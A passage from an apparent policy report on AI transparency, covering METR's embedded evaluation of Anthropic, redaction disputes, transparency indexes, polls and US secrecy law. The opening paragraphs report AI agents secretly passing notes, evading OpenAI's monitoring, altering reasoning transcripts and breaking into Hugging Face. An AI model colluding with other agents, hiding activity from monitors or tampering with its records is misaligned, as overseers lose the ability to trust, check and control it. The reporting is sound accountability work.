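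*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing, even though they had been passing notes to each other for months. This is a much larger failure than a miscounted survey answer. It also shows a limit of outside investigations, since METR arrived after the damage. An evaluator with regular access to the agents' records might have noticed the notes earlier, but the company's staff had that access and missed them.

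Investigators also have trouble reading such records. Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI said the agents had tried to cover their tracks and alter the transcripts of their reasoning. His colleague Alan Chan called the AI tools investigators used to go through the records "super, super unreliable". METR's counts of the agents are best treated as approximate.

At a briefing in Washington in September, Chan and Manning criticized how companies run their models internally. Chan said that models nobody outside has seen may not have gone through much safety testing, and that companies sometimes hadn't deployed internal safeguards. He thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents, but he didn't name any. The companies have admitted part of this. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said its models were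 running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests.

A company has some reason to switch off safeguards in a hacking test, because testers can't measure the hacking ability of a model that refuses to hack. But the public can't infer how safe a model is inside the company from tests of the version on sale. Chan similarly said that published evaluations may not have represented how companies used their models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

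### The pace of research at Anthropic

METR's longest stay inside a company was at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also gave them its forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models.

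Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence METR could publish was a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Other ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. The published evidence alone therefore supports a weaker conclusion than METR's, which also rests on evidence the public can't see.

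METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the proportion, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more of them. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave this estimate little weight, which seems right, because computing power still limits how many experiments staff can run.

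Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores for unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old pace, which a sceptic could still have argued for from the public models alone. An outsider then used the same chart to question METR's interpretation: dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted well. At that rate, a year of current progress equals about 20 months at the old pace, compared with about 23 months at METR's rate of 1.9. The disagreement is fairly small, but outsiders could not have had it if Anthropic had hidden the scores.

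### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August, before METR finished its investigation, Anthropic had said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

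The public statement agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false. METR's figures don't clearly contradict it either. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. This calculation is crude because AI was already helping researchers somewhat in the earlier period.

Even so, the public version left out how close to 2 Anthropic thought the factor was, and that it was unsure whether the factor was above or below 2. A reader could easily have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3. A year of research achieves what used to take about 16 months at a factor of 1.3, and almost two years at 1.97. This is the clearest case so far of an outsider finding that a company's public account was less informative than its private one.

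The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published this review and its longer assessment on November 5. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. METR's work may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic could have reached it anyway.

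### The dispute over redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it. METR reported that it could share its broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

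Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the same general reasons, possible misuse and commercial sensitivity, that the company gave for its Mythos Preview redactions. Anthropic gives evaluators deep access so that they can publish reasoned conclusions about things it won't publish itself. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster.

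This is a reasonable concern about bottlenecks in particular. A rival that knows which step is holding back the leader's research, and how the leader plans to get past it, can better judge where to spend its money. But the public needs the same information to judge whether progress will keep accelerating. Mowshowitz summarised METR as having found no bottleneck that would prevent continued acceleration, but noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis. He accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena could let legislators see the evidence without giving it to competitors, provided that Congress kept it confidential.

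In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), a personal essay from September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had already argued for publishing evidence as well as verdicts. She objected to the popular idea that evaluators should mainly verify companies' safety claims, because she thought most of those claims were too vague to verify. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on an alignment test may only have learned to pass that test. She argued that evaluators should therefore investigate as scientists do, by forming hypotheses, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as possible.

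Cotra expected publication to help in three ways:

- Companies could learn from each other in enough detail to copy a safety practice and see whether it works. They find it socially and legally difficult to share such details in private.
- Outside scientists could take part in setting safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees do from going faster.
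- Readers could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell a tough investigation from a friendly one.

Cotra didn't ask for full disclosure. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in explained its methods but left out the prompts and code, and she still thought a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. The November assessment fell well short of that standard. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

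Cotra's first point only partly conflicts with Anthropic's position. She wants companies to copy each other's safety practices, while Anthropic is afraid they will copy its research methods. A company could publish many details of how it monitors its agents without revealing how it trains them, although some of those details could help an attacker. Evidence about the speed of research is harder to publish without revealing research methods, because it describes what rivals want to copy. Her point about judging the evaluators still applies, and the November redactions made judging them much harder.

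### OpenAI publishes its pretraining loss

Two and a half weeks after METR's assessment came out, OpenAI published some figures that would normally be confidential. They measured how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, could predict text after pretraining alone. The text came from OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data. The measure, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, works like this:

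loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the word that came next)

A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. (Models actually predict pieces of words, but the principle is the same.)

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. In the example above, a year at the old rate would raise the model's probability for the correct word from 0.5 to 0.51, while a year at the new rate would raise it to 0.58.

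Others soon offered more ordinary explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied all the research it had accumulated in that time at once. If so, the line is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and the pace may not last. gw thought METR should have included this explanation.

The loss also misses improvements from later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Conversely, the loss shows a sharp break in 2026 that broader capability indexes don't. On December 5, METR offered a hypothesis as a possible explanation, that models differ in how well they use longer answers, according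 to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who admitted that the figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood but thought the need for shared safety measures was urgent enough to outweigh this. He hoped that companies could use perplexity to compare models and, eventually, to agree on a pace of development.

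Anthropic then published pretraining-loss measurements of its own. It had already shown METR some pretraining data in the autumn, although the public can't tell whether the redacted evidence included the same figures. The sequence suggests that companies may withhold some information mainly because they don't want to be the first to reveal it. If so, an agreement to publish at the same time might be enough to get them to release it.

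### Can METR hold a company to account?

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concluded that it was not, because METR lacked independence, staff and authority.

On independence, Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth a lot of money. Gyges also traced $10 million of METR's funding, through a RAND programme, to a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

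METR's record is the best reply to this, because METR hasn't simply endorsed its host. It judged Anthropic's February argument inadequate, disputed the August statement and told readers that most of its best evidence was missing. However, one member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer while METR was relying on that person's judgement. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review the work. The precaution was sensible, but the episode shows how closely the two groups of people are connected.

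METR had about 35 employees when Gyges wrote, and Anthropic had thousands. New funding should make that gap easier to narrow. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Anthropic has also brought in other evaluators. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company and the consulting firm Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Hiring enough experts may be harder than paying for them. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

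The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Unlike a bank, which can't expel its regulator, Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. The company used some of this power during the autumn investigation, when it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing resources between safety and improving its models. METR hadn't reached any conclusion on this and couldn't insist on continuing. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

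In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and six people from Apollo Research will spend four months assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's commitment.

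The contracts differ most in how much control the company has over what evaluators publish. For example, METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 and then let Anthropic edit its summary.

| Investigation | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|
| METR's pilot at four companies, May 2026 | Could redact its own information or withdraw silently, but couldn't veto the final report |
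| METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Could redact any non-public information, but METR could say so |
| Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could be a serious restriction, because employees are often the first to know when something has gone wrong and may not have documents to prove it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits the findings.

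## Indexes and surveys of disclosure

METR and other outside investigators have studied a few companies closely. Indexes cover more companies, but they mostly count what each has chosen to publish. Polls, expert surveys and open letters give some idea of what people want companies to disclose.

### A hundred yes-or-no questions

The most detailed count is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern how the company built its main model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 how people use it.

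The team asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. It collected public information about six others. Two team members scored every item separately, agreed on 89% of them and discussed the rest. Companies could then correct or add information, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

One indicator gives a company 1 point if it tested the model's risks before release and published the results when the model came out, and 0 otherwise. IBM reported seven scores for its Granite model, including 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal information, where higher is better. It got the point, as did AI21 Labs, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google, whose main model was Gemini 2.5, didn't. Transformer had criticised Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, which is too late to earn the point however good the report is.

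This example also shows that the scoring is crude. IBM earned as much for its seven numbers as it would have for a long system card. OpenAI got its point for o3, the model it had chosen with the team, although it had released another model, GPT-4.1, without a system card.

### Why the average fell

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

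The fall in the average score is partly due to a change in which companies the index covers. The four it scored for the first time averaged 21.5. Figures from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) imply that the nine companies in both of the last two editions fell by only five or six points on average. Among those nine, Mistral dropped from 55 to 18, Meta from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM rose by 31 points.

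The team also changed all but nine of the 100 indicators, making several stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Companies that write their own reports score about twice as high as the others, partly because they reveal things the team couldn't have found.

The best evidence of growing secrecy is therefore information that a company has stopped disclosing. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, and AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Neither company disclosed the same information in 2025. Both omissions are fairly minor, and neither concerns what a model can do.

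### What companies publish and what they keep back

The items on testing and safety are the most relevant to capability disclosure.

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Capability test results, at release | 12 |
| Security measures against theft of the weights | 8 |
| Levels of risk it would treat as unacceptable | 7 |
| Outside parties hired to assess risks | 5 |
| Risk test results, at release | 4 |
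| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

The last row affects how much anyone can trust the first, because a model that saw the test questions during training may score well without being very capable. No company said how often this had happened.

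Three times as many companies published capability results as published risk results. Wan and colleagues think this is because good capability scores attract customers, while risk results might help someone sue the company. If so, companies are doing almost the opposite of what the safety arguments recommend, because imitators generally gain more from news of a capability than from evidence of risk.

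Companies explained some of their omissions. Anthropic said that the information for 27 of the indicators was proprietary and that the company was protecting its competitive advantage. Google argued that the exact amount of computing used in training, combined with a model's size and design, could help competitors work out its approach. Competition is a plausible reason to withhold training details, but it doesn't explain why so few companies publish risk results.

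The index also gives points for the information that advocates of secrecy most want to protect. A company that disclosed everything except its data, computing power and training methods would lose all 34 points for how it built the model and score 66. Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35, and each got at most 3 of those 34 points. Anthropic therefore got at least 43 of the other 66 points and OpenAI at least 32, so their totals make them look more secretive about their models than they are.

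### Grades for safety and information sharing

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies by expert judgement instead of adding up points. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded the companies in six areas, with each expert grading only the areas they knew well. They could weight the 37 indicators however they liked. The institute then averaged the grades.

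The table compares the eight companies that appear in both indexes.

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 | Information sharing, 2026 | Overall safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | B+ | C+ |
| Google | 41 | B- | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | B- | C |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D- | F |
| Meta | 31 | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | D | D- |
| Mistral | 18 | D- | F |
| xAI | 14 | D | F |

The top three companies are the same in both indexes, but DeepSeek comes just ahead of Meta in one and well behind it in the other. DeepSeek scored only 20% on the transparency index's questions about risks. It disclosed a lot about how it built its model and little about the dangers, which is roughly the reverse of what Anthropic does.

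No company's grade for information sharing was lower than its overall grade. The ten indicators for information sharing include whether a company has signed voluntary commitments, answered the institute's own survey and endorsed a statement the institute organised calling for a ban on superintelligence. None directly covers whether the company publishes its tests for dangerous capabilities, so the grades may not mean that companies are better at talking about safety than at practising it. Those tests are covered in a separate area, risk assessment, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all got C+.

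The survey includes three questions about internal deployment. Five of the nine companies answered the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) also reported five respondents for the previous edition, which covered eight companies.

The experts also considered how companies monitor and control their models during internal use. This was one of four indicators in the existential safety area, where the highest grade was D+. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. OpenAI later evaluated GPT-6 Astra's alignment before using the model broadly inside the company.

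The transparency index has a larger limitation, because it scores only released models. If a company never released its best model, its score would depend on a weaker one. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies disclose their internal models' capabilities, use, safeguards and governance, and an index could score each of these disclosures.

### Statements that may not be true or useful

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume they are true. It also has trouble distinguishing a company with poor safety practices from one that has good practices but does not disclose them. Careful companies therefore have a reason to publish, but a low grade is hard to interpret.

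A developer can also earn credit for a true statement that gives readers little information. Anthropic's August statement about how much AI was speeding up its work would count as disclosure in most indexes, although METR found it less informative than the private version. Transformer describes an earlier example, in which OpenAI published its biological risk tests for o1-preview. An independent analyst who read them couldn't tell whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and wasn't sure OpenAI could tell either.

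Narrower audits can examine the quality of disclosure more closely. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) looked at what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI report about chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It marked each of five items as fully disclosed, partly disclosed or not reported. A company typically got a partial mark if it covered only one area or published summaries instead of the reasoning itself.

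These marks are more informative than a plain yes or no, but they depend more on the auditors' judgement. The auditors defined only the two ends of the scoring scale, 1 and 5, so the exact rankings are a rough guide. They recommend that someone with inside access to the companies repeat the work.

### What the public supports

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults released on September 30, found that 86% would require developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. Offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

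*Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, July 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal agency to regulate AI and for a government-designed safety test.

A company could meet an independent standard or pass a government test by disclosing information only confidentially. People who want everything published and people who want test results kept from China could both answer yes to these questions.

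A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. A company's own account of its safety tests is unlikely to reassure people who distrust its leaders unless someone they do trust has checked it. Some of them may not trust the government either.

When asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. These answers are weak evidence of their views on disclosure, because someone more worried about human misuse might want companies to hide dangerous capabilities from criminals, or might want early warning of them.

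The phrase "even if it slows down AI development" makes the 86% more impressive, because respondents heard about a drawback and still agreed. A fair question about disclosure would also need to mention its main drawback. For example, a pollster could divide a sample at random into three groups and ask:

1. Should AI companies have to publish the results of tests for dangerous capabilities?
2. Should they have to publish these results even if this helps foreign competitors?
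3. Should they have to give these results to a government agency that keeps them confidential?

Comparing the first two groups would show how much the drawback matters to people. Comparing the first and third would show whether they want to see the results themselves or would be satisfied if an official saw them.

### What experts and employees ask for

In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent a survey to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Of these, 98% agreed that companies building AGI should test their models for dangerous capabilities and allow third-party audits. On average, the respondents agreed with all 50 of the survey's proposals. One proposal was that companies should publish at least a summary of their internal risk assessments, except for proprietary information and anything dangerous to reveal. Most of the dispute about disclosure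 is over how wide those exceptions should be, so experts who agreed with the proposal could still disagree widely about what to withhold.

The experts Transformer quoted in 2025 wanted more than this, including test results, forecasts of risk and guarantees for whistleblowers. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wanted companies to announce breakthrough capabilities sooner after noticing them, so that the public has longer to prepare. The article argued for transparency, so it is a poor guide to how common such views are. One sympathetic reader complained that "we need transparency" was becoming a mantra, and asked how companies could share test results without leaking sensitive information.

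The best-known appeal from employees is "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter from June 2024. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, including Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI. They wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about their systems' capabilities and risks that the public didn't, and that not all of the companies could be relied on to share it voluntarily.

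The letter asked companies to stop punishing criticism and to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Employees would be free to go public with confidential information about risks only if such channels failed, and the signatories accepted that they should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily. Like most of the public and the experts in the 2023 survey, they wanted someone independent to be able to check on the companies.

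Thirteen signatories are too few to represent companies with thousands of employees, but all four current OpenAI employees among them withheld their names, while five of the seven former ones gave theirs. The current employees evidently thought it was risky to speak openly. Some laws now protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and Mills found many people willing to talk about unreleased models. Even so, the Future of Life Institute found that Meta was still enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company. Outsiders therefore can't assume that all is well at a company just because nobody there has complained in public.

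## National security secrecy rules and frontier AI research

Companies chose most of the secrecy described so far, but a government can also forbid them to disclose what they know. Classification restricts information by law to people who have a security clearance and need it for their work. No American law lets officials classify whatever a private AI company discovers. Officials instead have several narrower powers, which presidents and Congress created to deal with spies, nuclear weapons, patents and exports. The reach of these powers had become a practical question by December 2026, because the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American communications, was considering new limits on AI research into encryption.

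### What officials can classify

Presidents set the ordinary rules for classified information by executive order. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, an authorised official can classify information only if it meets three conditions:

- The US government owns it, controls it, or produced it (or had someone else produce it).
- It concerns one of the listed subjects, which include cryptology and scientific matters relating to national security.
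- The official can describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

The ownership condition excludes most research at AI companies. Suppose OpenAI's staff invent a training method on the company's own computers, with its own money. Officials can't classify the method under the order, even if it matters a great deal to national security, but they could if the staff had invented it under a defence contract.

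The legal position is less clear once a company reports a discovery to the government. Officials can classify their own analysis of it. But the order defines control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information, and an agency doesn't originate a discovery by receiving a report, so the company's own copy should stay unclassified.

### Information that is secret from the start

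Information about nuclear weapons falls under a stricter rule. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of the material for them. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that ordinary information is public until an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never seen a government document. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

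Anyone who communicates Restricted Data commits a crime if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe someone will use the data to injure it. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law.

A chatbot that combined public facts into a workable nuclear bomb design might be communicating Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson think it matters whether the developer keeps control of the model. If the company can filter the model's answers, perhaps only the answers are secret. If it plans to post the weights online and users could extract the design from them, the weights might have been secret since training.

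The "reason to believe" test could discourage companies from disclosing risks, because a developer that publicly warns that its models may soon help people build nuclear weapons gives prosecutors evidence that it knew of the danger. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and a process for testing models, because private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but not for smaller ones.

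The Act doesn't cover training methods, hacking or dangerous biology, however harmful they might be.

### Patent applications and exports

A patent application describes an invention in full, and the Patent Office normally publishes it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office must issue a secrecy order, which forbids the inventor to disclose the contents and delays the patent. When the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency only has to decide that publication *might* do harm. Each order lasts up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it. Inventors who obey an order can claim compensation. The penalties for breaking one can include loss of the patent and up to two years in prison.

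A developer can avoid all this by not applying for a patent. Companies that guard their training methods as trade secrets have little reason to apply.

Export controls cover more of what AI companies do. The Commerce Department restricts the transfer of certain technology abroad, and it counts sharing that technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. It used these powers in its June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

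The export rules generally exempt published information. They also exempt fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, unless the researchers have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A company may therefore need a licence to discuss an unpublished discovery with a foreign mathematician in its own office, even though posting the discovery on its website would usually put it beyond the export rules.

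### Secrecy by agreement

The government can also ask people to promise secrecy. Companies that do classified work must follow rules about their buildings, computers and staff, and employees with clearances sign nondisclosure agreements. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review, although the government didn't argue that his book contained classified information.

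Such promises avoid most constitutional problems but bind only the people who make them. A clearance only allows someone to see information that officials have already classified, so a mathematician with a clearance who discovers something without using government information hasn't necessarily discovered a government secret.

### When a court will stop publication

A prior restraint is an order that stops someone from publishing, rather than punishing them afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he couldn't say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

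The government did better in *United States v. The Progressive*. In 1979 Howard Morland wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* about how a hydrogen bomb works. He had used public sources and interviews, but the government argued that nobody had disclosed the article's concepts in combination before. A federal judge, Robert Warren, reluctantly granted a temporary ban on publication. Zhang and Henderson point out that Warren seemed to treat Morland's "reason to believe" as settled once the government had shown that the information could do harm.

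The ban lasted about six months. While the magazine was appealing, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher that contained similar information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* then published the article. No appeals court decided whether Congress can make privately discovered information secret from birth. Warren relied partly on a provision of the Atomic Energy Act that expressly allows injunctions, and no comparable statute covers AI research.

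*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a scheme to classify AI research would be a "classic prior restraint". The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. It might be able to show this for a paper that explained how to take control of a power grid, but it would find this much harder if it had only a general fear that better training methods will eventually lead to uncontrollable AI. Courts may give somewhat less protection to commercial research than to academic work.

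Restrictions on releasing a model would probably hold up better under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think it likely protects algorithms but not weights, and that a licensing system for models could survive if it gave developers fair procedures. The main litigation over software produced no binding precedent. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged the requirement that he get a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and a district court agreed that his code was speech.

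The government could more easily stop a company from selling a dangerous model than from telling people what the model can do. A table of test results is plainly speech and rarely contains instructions for causing harm.

### What would need a new law

Mark and Scher argue that the government would need authorisation from Congress to set up a licensing system for AI models or to classify private AI research. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims power over something of great economic or political importance. Emergency powers might cover a true emergency, but they are a poor basis for permanent rules.

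Existing law doesn't give the government a general power to do any of the following to a company that has signed no agreement:

- make its AI discoveries secret from birth
- make it submit research for approval before publishing
- require its researchers to hold clearances
- demand to see its discoveries before anyone else does

Congress could pass a statute modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, although it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Defining what was secret would also be difficult. Nuclear secrets concern a small set of devices and materials, but a training method that produces a better codebreaker may also produce a better maths tutor. Mark and Scher also warn that ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI.

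### Secret patents in the Second World War

The best evidence on how compulsory secrecy affects research comes from patents. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2023) studied more than 11,000 US patent applications that the government put under secrecy orders during the Second World War. Inventors couldn't disclose these inventions or apply for patents abroad, and the Patent Office stopped examining the applications. The orders fell most heavily on advanced fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. Because the government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended, Gross could see which inventions had been secret and what happened afterwards.

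The orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view. But companies shifted their patenting away from the fields where the government had imposed them, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after the war. The orders also held back both commercial use of the secret inventions and later inventions that built on them.

A company that stops patenting radar equipment may still be inventing it, so patent records can exaggerate the loss. Officials also chose fields that mattered to the war, and demand in those fields changed after it ended. Even so, the lasting shift suggests a risk for AI. If researchers expect the government to take control of their results, some will choose another subject. In encryption, that can mean losing people who know how to repair weaknesses, since they are often the same people who look for them.

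Secrecy orders are still common. According to Patent Office figures that the Federation of American Scientists publishes, the number in force passed 6,000 in 2022. The government typically adds only about a hundred a year, so most are old orders that it keeps renewing.

### The cryptography disputes of the 1970s

The NSA has tried to restrain private research on encryption before. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who said he was writing privately, warned an engineering society that publishing papers on cryptography might break arms-export rules. MIT temporarily stopped sending out its researchers' paper on RSA, a new public-key method. At a conference that autumn, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented work on behalf of two students because the university's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily than a student. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers concluded that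 the government couldn't constitutionally use those rules to make private researchers get a licence before disclosing ideas about cryptography.

In April 1978 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. It imposed another on Carl Nicolai and his partners, who had developed a cheap voice scrambler at their own expense. Davida's university protested publicly, and the government withdrew his order within about two months. It did not withdraw Nicolai's until October.

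The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a study group under the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes but couldn't require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

Voluntary review was legally safe because authors could refuse it, but for the same reason it couldn't stop anyone determined to publish. The government was embarrassed again despite this system in January 1987, when the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on a method of proving one's identity. The three researchers in Israel who invented it, including Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, had already presented the work abroad, and the government withdrew the order within days.

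### The encryption findings of 2026

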